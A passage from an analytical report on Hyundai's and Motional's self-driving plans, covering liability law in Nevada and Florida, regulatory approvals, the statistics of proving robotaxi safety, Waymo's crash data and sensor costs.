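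The reason for the failure is also unclear. Cars in the trial need temporary permits. The testing institute is part of the Korea Transportation Safety Authority, which had just enlarged the team that checks cars for those permits, so the evaluation may well have been one of these checks. Hyundai could have failed because the software drove badly or because the converted car had a fault largely unrelated to its driving.

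The postponement affects Hyundai's field demonstrations in Gwangju, and Lee gives no new date for them. Hyundai had planned to begin its Level 4 pilot there by the end of 2026, so it will probably miss that date. There is no sign that the company has changed the 2028 or 2029 launches because of the postponement.

This result could not have caused the delay to Atria AI, since Hyundai had announced the new schedule in September, but it is still a bad sign. A Level 4 prototype faces a harder task than the supervised system due in 2029, but this trial would have started with safety operators on board, and Hyundai apparently failed to reach even that stage on its first attempt. The company also wanted the Gwangju data to train Atria AI. If it passes on a second try in January, it will have lost very little. If the problem is in the driving software and takes months to fix, Hyundai will have less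 time for the basic functions.

Motional's progress is a poor guide to 42dot's, even though both belong to Hyundai's group. On 2 December, Motional sent out taxis with nobody at the wheel, while 42dot failed to qualify for a trial that would have had a person in the driver's seat.

### Whether Hyundai now depends too much on Nvidia

Critics complain that Hyundai is too slow and that it relies too much on Nvidia. 황 reports concern that 2029 is late for closing the gap with competitors, and an industry official who spoke to Lee in December warned that foreign rivals could make a bigger leap while Hyundai waits. But Nvidia is the supplier that makes Hyundai faster, so dropping it to end the reliance would make Hyundai much slower.

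The worry about relying on Nvidia is reasonable. Nvidia can offer its Hyperion 10 reference design to any carmaker, so it gives Hyundai no lasting advantage over competitors who buy it too. If driving software becomes one of the main reasons people choose a car, Nvidia could also ask for a larger share of the price, while Hyundai supplies the bodies and batteries that matter less to customers. The partnership already extends to data centres and to the humanoid robots made by Boston Dynamics, which Hyundai owns, so a dispute over cars could harm that work too.

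At the press day, Park said, "Our partnership with Nvidia is not about leaving our destiny entirely in their hands." Hyundai will design the system jointly with Nvidia and use data from the Nvidia-based cars to train Atria AI. Under this plan, the cars sold in 2028 would help Hyundai replace the Nvidia-based software with Atria AI.

That is a good answer for the software, provided Hyundai's contract lets it use the data this way, but a weaker one for the hardware. Lee reported in September that Hyundai, Kia, 42dot and Motional are all standardising their sensors around Hyperion 10. This makes it easier for them to share data, but it also means that Atria AI is being developed on a sensor layout that Nvidia designed. Even if Hyundai launches its own software on time in 2029, it could still find it expensive to leave Nvidia.

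Park's years at Nvidia are a reason to question his choice of supplier, but they also mean he knows what its system can do. The industry official who warned about foreign rivals still called using Nvidia's system as a stopgap pragmatic, and thought Hyundai could use its factories and worldwide sales network to spread good software quickly once it had some.

A further delay to Atria AI would test Park's assurance. Hyundai could keep selling Nvidia-based cars, and most customers would not notice. That protects the company from another two-year gap, but it also removes much of the pressure to finish Atria AI. Each year of good sales with Nvidia's software would make the in-house project harder to justify.

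## Who is responsible for the driving, and who must approve it

The Korea Daily's first reason why Hyundai's robotaxis came before its Level 2++ personal cars is that the driver is responsible for accidents at Level 2++, while a company is responsible at Level 4. This is an odd explanation, because Hyundai should find the personal car easier to launch if the customer is liable. The rule is also only roughly right for the United States. A Florida jury held Tesla partly liable for a crash that happened while a human was supposed to be supervising, and Nevada has no general rule on who pays when a driverless taxi hurts someone.

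### One crash in two cars

Suppose an Ioniq 5 turns left across traffic in Las Vegas, misjudges the speed of an oncoming motorcycle and knocks the rider off. The rider's medical bills and lost wages come to $900,000.

In the first version, set in 2029, a customer is using Hyundai's Level 2++ system in their own car. The customer is the driver. The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 482A* (2026), the state's law on automated vehicles, does not change this, because it covers only cars with systems designed for Level 3, 4 or 5. The rider's lawyer has a simple case, because a driver turning left must give way to oncoming traffic and this one did not. The car's mistake is no defence, since the driver was responsible for watching the car.

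The driver's insurer pays only up to the policy limit, and Nevada requires only $25,000 of cover for each injured person. The rider's lawyer therefore has good reason to look for a defendant with more money, and Hyundai is the obvious one. To win against Hyundai, the rider has to prove that the product's design or warnings were defective. That requires expert witnesses and software records, and it often takes years.

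In the second version, the car is one of Motional's taxis, with nobody at the wheel. Under the same chapter, no Nevada traffic law requires a human driver in a Level 4 car while the system is driving, and the system is treated as performing the physical acts the law would otherwise require of a driver. These rules make the taxi legal, but they do not specify whom the rider should sue. The candidates are Motional, which developed the system; Aviari Services, the Uber subsidiary that obtained approval for the taxi service; and Hyundai, which built the car.

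Nevada's law was clearer while Motional's cars still carried safety operators. The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 706A* (2026), which deals with ride-hailing, covers companies that offer automated rides with an employee on board to monitor the car, and makes them liable for damages as if they were ordinary ride-hailing drivers. Motional's supervised Uber rides seem to fit that description, so a rider could have made a claim against Motional as if it were a careless driver, without having to prove a defect in the software. This is the only Nevada provision that makes clear who must pay, but it applies only if the employee is physically in the car. It therefore has not covered Motional's driverless rides since the company removed its operators on 2 December.

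The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 706B* (2026), on driverless taxis, has no equivalent, but it requires the permit holder to carry at least $1.5 million of insurance for each crash. The opening summary of the original act, the Nevada Legislature's *AB69* (2017), describes this as insurance for tort liabilities, meaning claims from people the taxi harms. Legislators evidently expected the taxi business to pay. The rider would probably collect the $900,000 more easily from that business than from a private driver with a cheap policy, and the companies would then argue over their shares.

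Hyundai might have some protection, because Nevada law shields the original manufacturer when a third party converts its car into an autonomous one and the conversion causes a defect. But Hyundai builds this car as a robotaxi and owns most of Motional, so a court might not accept that a third party converted it. Since 2025, ride-hailing platforms in Nevada have not been vicariously liable for their drivers, so an injured person cannot make Uber pay simply because the driver was working through its app. But state law defines a driver as a natural person, so this protection does not appear to cover Uber when the taxi has no driver.

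The Korea Daily's Level 4 rule is therefore a good prediction of who would pay in Las Vegas, though Nevada has not made it law.

### When the manufacturer shares the loss at Level 2

The rule is less accurate for Level 2 systems. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, an older and simpler Level 2 system than FSD (Supervised). When he bent down to pick up his phone, the car went past a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph, crossed a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

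In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault in Benavides v. Tesla and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages, according to iFeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. If $43 million is a third of the loss, the whole loss was about $130 million and McGee's share was twice Tesla's.

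The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep them attentive, and encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla replied that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and that he alone was to blame. The verdict matters for every Level 2 system because both sides could point to real failings. A driver's negligence does not clear a manufacturer that could have foreseen it and designed against it.

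In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The appeal was still pending in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

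The Chamber supports Tesla, arguing that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, and an association of property and casualty insurers joined its brief. The attorneys general of all three states in the circuit want the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times the compensation for the whole loss would be far more than the jury awarded, so the limit would reduce the punitive damages only if the court multiplied Tesla's $43 million share. The punitive damages would then be about $129 million, and Tesla would owe about $172 million in total.

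Florida's legislature has also considered a bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems. It stalled in committee in March 2026, but iFeng notes that its sponsor can bring it back.

The Benavides verdict does not settle who is liable, because it is under appeal and other cases have ended differently. In 2023, California juries cleared Tesla in two Autopilot trials. In September 2025, a month after the Benavides verdict, Tesla settled a California case over a 2019 crash that killed 15-year-old Jovani Maldonado, so no jury decided who was at fault. A settlement does not prove fault, but manufacturers do sometimes pay for crashes in cars that a human was supposed to supervise.

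If a jury divided the blame for the imaginary motorcycle crash as the Miami jury did for the real one, the driver would owe $600,000 and Hyundai $300,000, before any punitive damages. Hyundai could answer the Benavides complaint about where the system was used, because a Level 2++ system is meant for city junctions. It would be more exposed to the complaint about attention, because an owner who has watched the car make two hundred good left turns is likely to be looking at a phone during the next one, and Hyundai could hardly claim that this was unforeseeable.

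### Why supervision gets worse as the system gets better

A driver who has to correct the system every few minutes stays alert. If the system improves until it needs help only once every several months, the driver has to watch for hours while nothing happens, and people are bad at that.

A made-up example shows how this can cancel out an improvement. Suppose the first system makes a dangerous mistake every 10 miles, and its nervous driver misses one mistake in 10,000. The car crashes about once in 100,000 miles. A better system makes a dangerous mistake only every 1,000 miles, but its relaxed driver misses one in 50. That car crashes about once in 50,000 miles, twice as often as the first, even though its software makes a hundredth as many dangerous mistakes. Real drivers may not relax that much, but a manufacturer cannot work out how safe a Level 2++ car is from the software alone.

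In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body that insurers fund, 14 volunteers each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Together they drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded within seconds, often by nudging the steering wheel. But over the weeks they learned to stop the warnings without keeping their attention on the road. They more often looked away or did something else around the time of a warning, and they took their hands off the wheel again sooner afterwards.

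The other study followed 29 volunteers in a Volvo S90. They were distracted more than 30% of the time they used its Level 2 system, and many became more distracted as they got used to it. Both samples are small, and neither study shows how many crashes the distraction caused. The systems were also simpler than Level 2++, so the results may understate how distracted Level 2++ drivers would be. A car that also handles traffic lights and turns gives its driver even less to do.

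Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with driver monitoring. The older method is a sensor in the steering wheel that detects touch or a slight turning force. It cannot detect whether the driver is looking at the road, and a hand resting on the wheel may not register. The newer method is an infrared camera that tracks the driver's head and eyes. If the driver looks away for too long, the car shows a message, then sounds a chime, and may finally slow down and keep the system off for the rest of the trip. Cameras are much better at detecting a driver who is reading messages, but they can miss one who faces the road while thinking about something else.

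In March 2024 the same institute rated the safeguards on 14 partly automated systems, looking at how well they monitored drivers and how they responded to inattention. It rated eleven of them poor, including both of the systems it tested from Genesis, Hyundai's luxury brand. Those were highway systems, and Hyundai has time to improve by 2028, but it will need better driver monitoring as well as better driving software.

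Motional avoided this problem by removing the person. While it still used safety operators, it could train them, limit their shifts and dismiss the careless ones. Such controls can still fail. In 2018 a safety operator in an Uber test car was streaming a television show when the car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. Hyundai will have much less control over its customers than Uber had over that employee.

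### Approvals for the taxi

Motional's car had to meet requirements from the federal government, Nevada and Uber before it could carry paying passengers without an operator.

1. Federal safety standards. A carmaker certifies for itself that a new model meets the US standards, which cover matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection. No agency approves the model first, and none of the standards tests how well automated software drives in traffic. Motional describes the Ioniq 5 robotaxi as one of the first Level 4-capable cars with this certification. Keeping a steering wheel made that easier. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, built a vehicle without one, and Transport Topics reports that federal regulators opened a public comment period on it as a step towards paid rides.

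2. Nevada's vehicle law. The Nevada Legislature requires an autonomous car to have the federal certification label before the state will register it. The car must be capable of obeying traffic law. If its driving system fails, a Level 4 car must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a reasonably safe state such as a complete stop. Before testing on public roads, a company must also show $5 million of insurance or post a bond for that amount.

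3. A taxi permit. On 20 August 2026 Nevada's transport regulator approved Aviari's application to run up to 1,000 driverless cars in its first 12 months, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026). Dnistran, in *Nevada Opens The Door To Thousands Of Paid Robotaxis*, reports that Uber will use both Motional and Zoox cars under it. Aviari had to meet the regulator's conditions before receiving the permit itself, and then had 120 days to begin.

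4. Checks on each car. The permit holder must have every taxi inspected before it enters service and at least once a year afterwards. It also has to give the regulator a sworn statement that the car qualifies, under the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice to Authority confirming vehicle meets certain requirements; issuance of decal*.

5. Uber's own rules. Uber reviews its partners' approach to safety before they operate on its network, as it explains in Uber's *Standing Up for Safety*. The review covers the organisation as well as the car: the first component of the assessment in Uber's *2025 Safety Guidelines for Autonomous Mobility and Delivery Providers* (2025) is "Safety of the Organization". Motional says its robotaxis meet all of Uber's guidelines.

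The permit allows service anywhere in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, within the operational design domain that the regulator approved. The permitted area includes the airport, but a company needs separate permission from the county's aviation department to serve it, which may be why Motional does not. Aviari must also ask the regulator before changing the service area or operating conditions, so Motional cannot expand its territory just because its software improves.

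Nevada has a fairly thorough procedure for approving a taxi business but a limited one for approving the system that drives its cars. None of the state requirements is a driving test. The Nevada Legislature does not let the motor-vehicle department add requirements for operating autonomous cars, and it bars other state and local bodies from regulating the technology. The transport regulator can suspend a permit or impose fines of up to $100,000 for a wilful violation that endangers the public, but only if the danger is unrelated to the vehicle law. For breaches of the vehicle law, the motor-vehicle department's fines are capped at $2,500.

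Much of the scrutiny comes after the launch. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, requires manufacturers and operators to report some crashes within five days and certain other crashes of automated cars monthly. Nevada law also requires the permit holder to report its crashes over the first six and twelve months, with the highest, lowest and average payments for injuries and property damage. Individual companies' figures, including Aviari's, stay confidential.

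### Approvals for the personal car

The Level 2++ car needs far fewer approvals in the United States. Hyundai certifies that the car meets the same federal standards and may then sell it. The company needs no permit for the driving system, no approved service area and no inspection of each car by a taxi company. Nevada's rules for autonomous vehicles do not apply, and a customer can drive into Arizona without seeking approval. Some states restrict marketing. California, for example, forbids carmakers to advertise a Level 2 system in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think it is autonomous.

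Federal regulators can still act once the car is on the road. The current crash-reporting order, in force since June 2025, covers Level 2 systems as well as automated ones, according to NHTSA. Regulators can also investigate a defect and press for a recall. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse, and changed the software remotely. The recall confirmed that weak driver monitoring can count as a safety defect even when the driver is legally responsible.

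European regulators do more of their checking before a model goes on sale. A carmaker first needs type approval, meaning that a national authority must approve the design. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets the requirements for "driver control assistance systems", including Level 2 systems that can carry out manoeuvres. The car must check that the driver is engaged, warn a driver who looks away for more than a few seconds, and take stronger action if the warnings fail. The manufacturer must also report on the system's safety after launch.

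The regulation restricted manoeuvres that a car starts without the driver's command, and later changes have loosened it mainly for motorways. Approval is therefore difficult for city driving, which is what the second plus sign in "Level 2++" refers to. A manufacturer whose system goes beyond the regulation can ask one EU country to exempt it as new technology, but other EU countries can decide whether to accept that exemption. Hyundai might therefore sell the same car with different abilities in Texas, Germany and France.

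In South Korea, as in the United States, manufacturers of ordinary cars certify that their own models meet national standards, and the government can test cars and order recalls afterwards. But Korea's standards have mostly followed the UN's more cautious approach to steering assistance, so self-certification gives Hyundai less freedom at home than in the United States. Under the US-Korea trade agreement, American-built cars that meet US standards can be sold there, which could give an importer more freedom than Hyundai has with cars it builds in Korea.

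Korea's approach to Level 4 is stricter than Nevada's. The evaluation that Hyundai failed in Gwangju was for a trial with safety operators on board, while Nevada required no comparable evaluation before Motional's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. That difference partly explains where Hyundai's first driverless service started, though Motional is an American company and would probably have started in the United States anyway.

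### How much of the order the law explains

If approvals alone determined the order in the United States, Hyundai's Level 2++ personal cars would have come before its robotaxis. The robotaxi must meet every requirement for the personal car and also needs several permissions, and its operator can expect to pay for crashes the system causes. Hyundai could legally sell a Level 2++ car to Americans now if it had one ready.

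The law makes a small taxi service manageable. Motional needs to satisfy one state and one ride-hailing company, and it knows roughly how much cover it must have for each crash from the insurance requirement. The risk from Level 2++ cars is less predictable, because any owner who stops paying attention could bring Hyundai a case like Benavides. With hundreds of thousands of these cars on the road, that risk is a sensible reason to spend longer on driver monitoring. It also lends some support to Park Min-woo's argument against releasing a half-finished system, though he did not mention liability when he made it.

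Law may explain some of the wait in particular countries, but it cannot explain a 2028 date everywhere. Hyundai has set aside 2029 for the added work of preparing Atria AI for safety certification abroad, but the first Level 2++ cars are due a year earlier and use Nvidia's system. Even if European approval were slow, Hyundai could start in the United States and add Europe later.

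## Limited service areas and the evidence needed for safety

Nevada does not test how well a robotaxi drives, so Motional had to judge for itself when its cars could operate without a driver. It made that judgement easier by choosing where and when they would drive, and by keeping them in good condition. Because a small taxi service covers so few miles, even mediocre software would cause few crashes, and it takes a very long time to find out how good the software is.

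### How a taxi operator narrows the problem

Each Motional car carries a map that includes lanes, traffic controls and places for pedestrians, according to Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026). The company uses maps, routes and weather tracking to set the operational design domain, and it can exclude whatever the system handles badly. For example, its driverless service avoids highways, although the company had already driven its robotaxis at 75 mph on Hyundai's proving ground in California (Motional, 2025).

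Motional also chooses where the cars stop. It serves hundreds of pick-up and drop-off points, few enough for staff to study each one and remove any where cars keep getting stuck. Uber makes these restrictions less of a problem. If a trip starts or ends outside the area, the app sends a human driver, and the passenger may never know that a robotaxi was unavailable.

Under its grounding policy, Motional can take one car, part of the fleet or all of it out of service because of severe weather, poor data connections, crashes, suspected faults or problems with permits. Any employee who sees an immediate danger can file a "Red Button" report asking for a stop. Cars return to service only after staff have evaluated and dealt with the problem.

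The cars also return to a depot, where staff clean and charge them overnight. Each morning, every car due to work that day gets a 16-step visual inspection. This should keep a taxi with a cracked sensor cover out of service, whereas a private owner might ignore the same damage for months.

Remote assistance handles some of the remaining cases. Motional's *Safety Drives Us* explains that the onboard software checks whether a remote agent's suggestion is safe and can request another. If the car has left its operational design domain, the agent can also make it stop safely.

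Motional says that remote assistance is not a failsafe. A remote agent needs time to understand the scene, so they can help a car that is waiting behind a delivery van but not one that is about to hit a cyclist. Remote assistance mainly lets Motional launch without automating every slow, awkward situation, but the software must still handle fast ones alone.

A Hyundai owner might switch on a Level 2++ system in a small Minnesota town in February, with road salt covering one of the cameras, worn tyres, snow hiding the lane markings, and a junction ahead that no Hyundai engineer has ever seen. The car may detect the dirty camera and switch the system off. Otherwise the owner has to decide whether the conditions are suitable and then watch for mistakes.

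Hyundai could also restrict its system, by blocking city driving in snow or by allowing it only in towns that its engineers have tested and adding more through remote updates. But a Hyundai customer will already have paid for the option, whereas an Uber passenger loses nothing when Motional turns down a trip. Fewer people will therefore buy the option if Hyundai excludes more towns.

### What remains difficult inside the area

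A small service area has fewer kinds of junction, but people there behave in as many different ways as they do elsewhere. Las Vegas has crowds of pedestrians, some of them drunk, and Motional's cars have also met heavy traffic and sandstorms there. A car can use a map to locate a crossing, but not to tell that a pedestrian is about to run across the road to catch up with friends.

Emergency vehicles can appear anywhere in the service area. The car has to detect a fire engine, determine where it is coming from and get out of its way, which may require something the car would normally avoid, such as stopping in an odd place. Motional plans to use microphones to detect sirens. It also teaches police and fire crews how to deal with its cars, and can send staff to the scene.

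Traffic in hotel forecourts is slow but confusing. Forecourts often have few lane markings, and drivers work out who goes first by eye contact or follow a valet's wave. Motional can choose the better forecourts, but it cannot avoid them all in a city where so many passengers travel to or from hotels.

Removing the driver creates some new problems. A passenger might open a door in moving traffic or grab the steering wheel, with no employee in the car to intervene. Motional's cars are supposed to stop as soon as they safely can if a door opens. If someone tampers with the controls, the system ignores the input, shows a warning and may stop the car and call staff. A Level 2++ car needs few of these safeguards because it has a driver.

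### How Motional tested its system

Motional organised its evidence as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk in a particular use and place. Motional modelled the case mainly on UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. It has to show that it runs the operation responsibly, that the car can cope with failed components, and that the system drives competently.

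Testing starts in simulation. In synthetic simulation, engineers build virtual scenes, including ones too dangerous or rare to test on the road. In resimulation, they replay an event that a real car recorded and check how new software would have responded. Replays are more realistic, but the recorded road users may not react to what the new software does. If it brakes earlier than the old software did, a motorcyclist in the recording may carry on as though nothing had changed.

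Motional puts each major software release through "15 years" of simulated driving. That could mean about 200,000 miles, based on the roughly 13,000 miles an American driver covers each year, or about 2.6 million miles, based on a car driving day and night at 20 mph. The lower figure fits better with Motional's statement that it resimulates software against hundreds of thousands of miles before an update reaches public roads. The difficulty of the miles matters more than their number, but we can't infer their difficulty from either total.

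Motional repeats dangerous situations with a real car on closed courses and compares the results with its simulations. It also trains safety operators and remote staff on these courses. On public roads, the cars then encounter situations the engineers did not anticipate. They have driven in Las Vegas, in snow, sleet and fog in Pittsburgh, and in heavy rain in Singapore.

The testing starts again whenever the software changes. Motional tests new versions daily and promotes the most promising ones. The best candidate goes through a longer validation campaign, and a board of Motional's senior staff then decides whether it may drive without an operator. Laura Major, Motional's chief executive, says that the move to end-to-end software makes validation more important, so the company is writing more detailed criteria and test scenarios (Awan, 2026, *Motional to launch fully driverless Level 4 robotaxis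 in Las Vegas*).

### What TÜV SÜD checked

TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, first assessed Motional as part of a two-year safety review that Motional completed before its first driverless tests in February 2021. TÜV SÜD's *AV Permit for Motional* describes 18 months of work covering vehicle safety, electronic failures and cybersecurity. The resulting permit applied to part of the fleet, on defined routes in Las Vegas, with a "safety steward" in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. The permit was TÜV SÜD's own certificate, which American law did not require.

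In 2022 Motional brought TÜV SÜD back to evaluate the Ioniq 5 robotaxi. For the current driverless service, TÜV SÜD confirmed that Motional's safety-case programme conforms to a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. It also assessed the structure of the safety argument and reviewed supporting evidence against set criteria.

This is useful because an outsider can spot an unsupported claim or an overlooked hazard. But it doesn't show that the cars are safer than human drivers, since a well-built argument can still rest on an estimate that turns out to be wrong. The conclusions Motional has reported concern the programme and the structure of the case, and do not include an expected crash rate.

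Motional's self-assessment and safety web page list the standards it follows and the things it measures, such as collisions, near misses, harsh manoeuvres and traffic violations, and the company offers a white paper with more detail on the safety case. The self-assessment and web page do not give the results of those measurements, the scores the system had to reach, or how often safety operators had to step in. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published the twelve acceptance criteria it uses before deployment (Waymo, 2025). It also publishes crash data, which are more informative than any description of a process.

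### What a million clean miles can prove

A car that has driven *n* miles without a particular kind of crash could still have a true crash rate well above zero, because it may have been lucky. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). Statisticians commonly reject any rate that would produce no crashes over that distance less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 makes *rn* about 3, so the highest rate not rejected, called the 95% upper bound, is about 3/*n*.

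After a million miles without a crash, the bound is therefore 3 crashes per million miles. Whether that is good depends on the kind of crash. The first three human crash rates below are Waymo's benchmarks for the areas where it operates. The rate for deaths, 1.25 per 100 million miles, is an assumption.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed to show a rate no worse |
|---|---|---|
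| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash that sets off an airbag | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0125 | 240 million |

The assumed death rate is about right for the United States. Motional (2022) reports 43,000 road deaths in 2021, and Waymo reports 3.2 trillion miles driven in 2022, which works out to about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles.

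A fleet of 50 taxis, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would drive 2.5 million miles a year, so it would need 96 years without a death to reach 240 million. A single death would raise the requirement to about 380 million miles. Even a system that caused half as many deaths per mile as human drivers would have about a 78% chance of at least one death in 240 million miles, and so of failing the test.

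No company can therefore drive enough before launch to prove that its death rate is low, so developers rely heavily on simulation and safety cases. At launch, someone has to accept a risk that can be estimated but not yet measured.

Motional's own record is weaker evidence than its mileage suggests. The company reports 2.6 million miles of supervised testing on public roads and, in its self-assessment, more than 2 million autonomous miles without an "at-fault" incident. That claim does not cover crashes that Motional blames on someone else. Waymo's benchmarks count crashes regardless of fault, so the two records cannot be compared directly.

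The safety operators are a bigger problem because they can keep the record clean even if the software is unsafe. Suppose the software made a dangerous error every 100,000 miles and the operators caught 97% of them. In 2.6 million miles it would make 26 errors. The operators would miss fewer than one on average, and there would be a 46% chance that they missed none. Without operators, 50 taxis running the same software would make 25 uncaught dangerous errors a year.

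Motional can partly correct for this by replaying each intervention in simulation to see whether the car would have crashed without it. It also gave driverless rides to pre-selected Uber passengers in 2023, well before it opened the service to the public, and later ran driverless tests in Las Vegas alongside supervised ones. Driverless miles matter most as evidence, but Motional has not disclosed how many it has driven.

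The old software may also account for more than half of the 2.6 million miles, since Motional had already counted 1.5 million when it began driverless testing in 2021.

### Fifty taxis and half a million cars

A small fleet makes safety hard to measure, but it also limits the harm that errors can cause. Suppose the 50 taxis operate alongside 500,000 Hyundai and Kia cars whose owners each use a Level 2++ system for 3,000 miles a year, and that both systems make an error once every 10 million miles that would cause a crash if nobody corrected it.

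At a rate of one dangerous error per 10 million miles, the taxis would average one every four years, because they drive 2.5 million miles a year. The personal cars drive 1.5 billion miles a year with the system on, so they would average 150 errors a year. Their drivers will catch some of these, but the taxis have no driver to catch theirs.

| Share of errors that drivers catch | Crashes a year in the personal cars | Compared with the taxis |
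|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150 | 600 times as many |
| 50% | 75 | 300 times |
| 90% | 15 | 60 times |
| 99% | 1.5 | 6 times |
| 99.83% | 0.25 | the same |

Drivers would have to catch 599 of every 600 errors to bring the total down to the taxis' level. Hyundai could not count on that, because drivers' attention drifts when a system works well.

If drivers catch 90% of the errors, a personal car crashes once per 100 million miles with the system on, and a taxi once per 10 million. Each owner is then ten times safer than each taxi passenger over the same distance, yet Hyundai's personal cars have 60 times as many crashes in total as its taxis. A company can launch a taxi with a worse crash rate than its personal cars and still see fewer crashes from the taxis, because it has so few of them.

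Assuming equal software favors the personal car, which has to drive in places its engineers have never seen. If that made its error rate ten times higher, there would still be 150 crashes a year even if drivers caught 90% of the errors.

But Hyundai doesn't have to turn the system on in half a million cars at once. If it started with 5,000 owners, they would drive 15 million miles a year and encounter 1.5 dangerous errors. If drivers caught 90% of those errors, there would be 0.15 crashes a year, fewer than in the taxis. A gradual release is fairly easy in cars that can receive remote updates. The size of the fleet therefore justifies caution about a mass launch, but it does little to explain why Hyundai will have no Level 2++ cars on the road before 2028.

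A large fleet also produces evidence quickly. The 500,000 cars would cover 240 million miles in about two months. The data would show how safe the cars are with their drivers watching, which is what a buyer of a Level 2++ car needs to know. It would not show whether the system could drive alone.

### What Waymo has shown

Waymo has driven enough to measure its safety directly. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

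Waymo compares these miles with all human driving in the same areas, rather than with a national average. For the human crash rate, it uses police-reported crashes involving passenger vehicles on surface streets, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. For its own cars, it counts every crash in which a Waymo car in traffic hit something or was hit, regardless of fault.

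Average human drivers covering the same distance would have been in about 58 crashes involving a serious injury or death. Waymo's cars were in 3, or 95% fewer. Luck could have played a part in such a small count, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, just under 9 crashes, would be about 85% fewer. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

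The results vary by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had an estimated 404. The improvement was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. Even a carefully driven car can do little to avoid being hit from behind by an inattentive driver.

These are strong results, and Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. Their study covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports. Waymo has since driven nearly five times as far, and the advantage has held up. The company also releases the underlying data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

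The comparison has gaps. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly three-quarters. The figures exclude freeways, include little or no snow and do not adjust for the time of day. Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but that cannot explain the drop in airbag crashes, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo's advantage over a sober, attentive driver would be smaller.

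Waymo does not yet claim a lower death rate. It has driven more than 240 million miles, but that benchmark applies only to a record with no deaths and a comparison with the national death rate. Waymo says it has too few miles to find a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes in the places where it operates.

These results don't establish how safe Motional's cars are. Motional cites its competitors' results in its self-assessment, and they show that a driverless taxi can be much safer than the average driver. But Waymo's record depends on Waymo's own sensors, software, maps and staff, and Las Vegas is not among the five areas in the study. At the launch, nobody outside Motional had the figures to tell whether its cars were as safe as Waymo's or less safe than a human driver.

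Motional could start to show whether its taxis are safer than human drivers fairly soon if its fleet grows. Fifty taxis would be in about nine injury crashes a year at the human rates in Waymo's areas, but fewer than two at Waymo's own rate, a difference large enough to show up within a year or so. Evidence on serious injuries would take longer, since the same fleet would need nearly six years without one to show that it matches the human benchmark.

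## Sensor costs in a taxi fleet and in a car for sale

A small fleet can also carry equipment that would be far too expensive in a mass-market car. If each taxi needs $20,000 of extra hardware, equipping 50 taxis costs $1 million, which Hyundai can easily afford. Equipping 500,000 personal cars the same way would cost $10 billion. The Korea Daily calls vehicle price the most realistic barrier to bringing robotaxi technology to ordinary cars. That argument holds for a complete set of robotaxi equipment but is now weak for lidar, which people usually blame for the high price.

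### What each car carries

When Motional (2021) unveiled the Ioniq 5 robotaxi, it said the car had more than 30 cameras, radars and lidars. Motional's *Level 4 Autonomous Vehicles*, which describes its current technology, gives the same figure. Korea JoongAng Daily reported 29 sensors in January 2026 and broke the total down by type. Motional may have changed the design since 2021, or its total may include sensors that the newspaper left out, such as the ultrasonic ones that Hyundai Motor Group mentions.

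At the September press day, 42dot showed an Ioniq 6 that it uses to test Atria AI and an Ioniq 5 that collects training data. In the table, the sensor details for these two cars come from 최, and those for the planned Nvidia-based cars come from the Reuters report of September 2026.

| Car | Cameras | Radars | Lidars | Ultrasonic sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motional's Ioniq 5 robotaxi | 13 | 11 | 5 (4 short-range, 1 long-range) | Some, number unknown |
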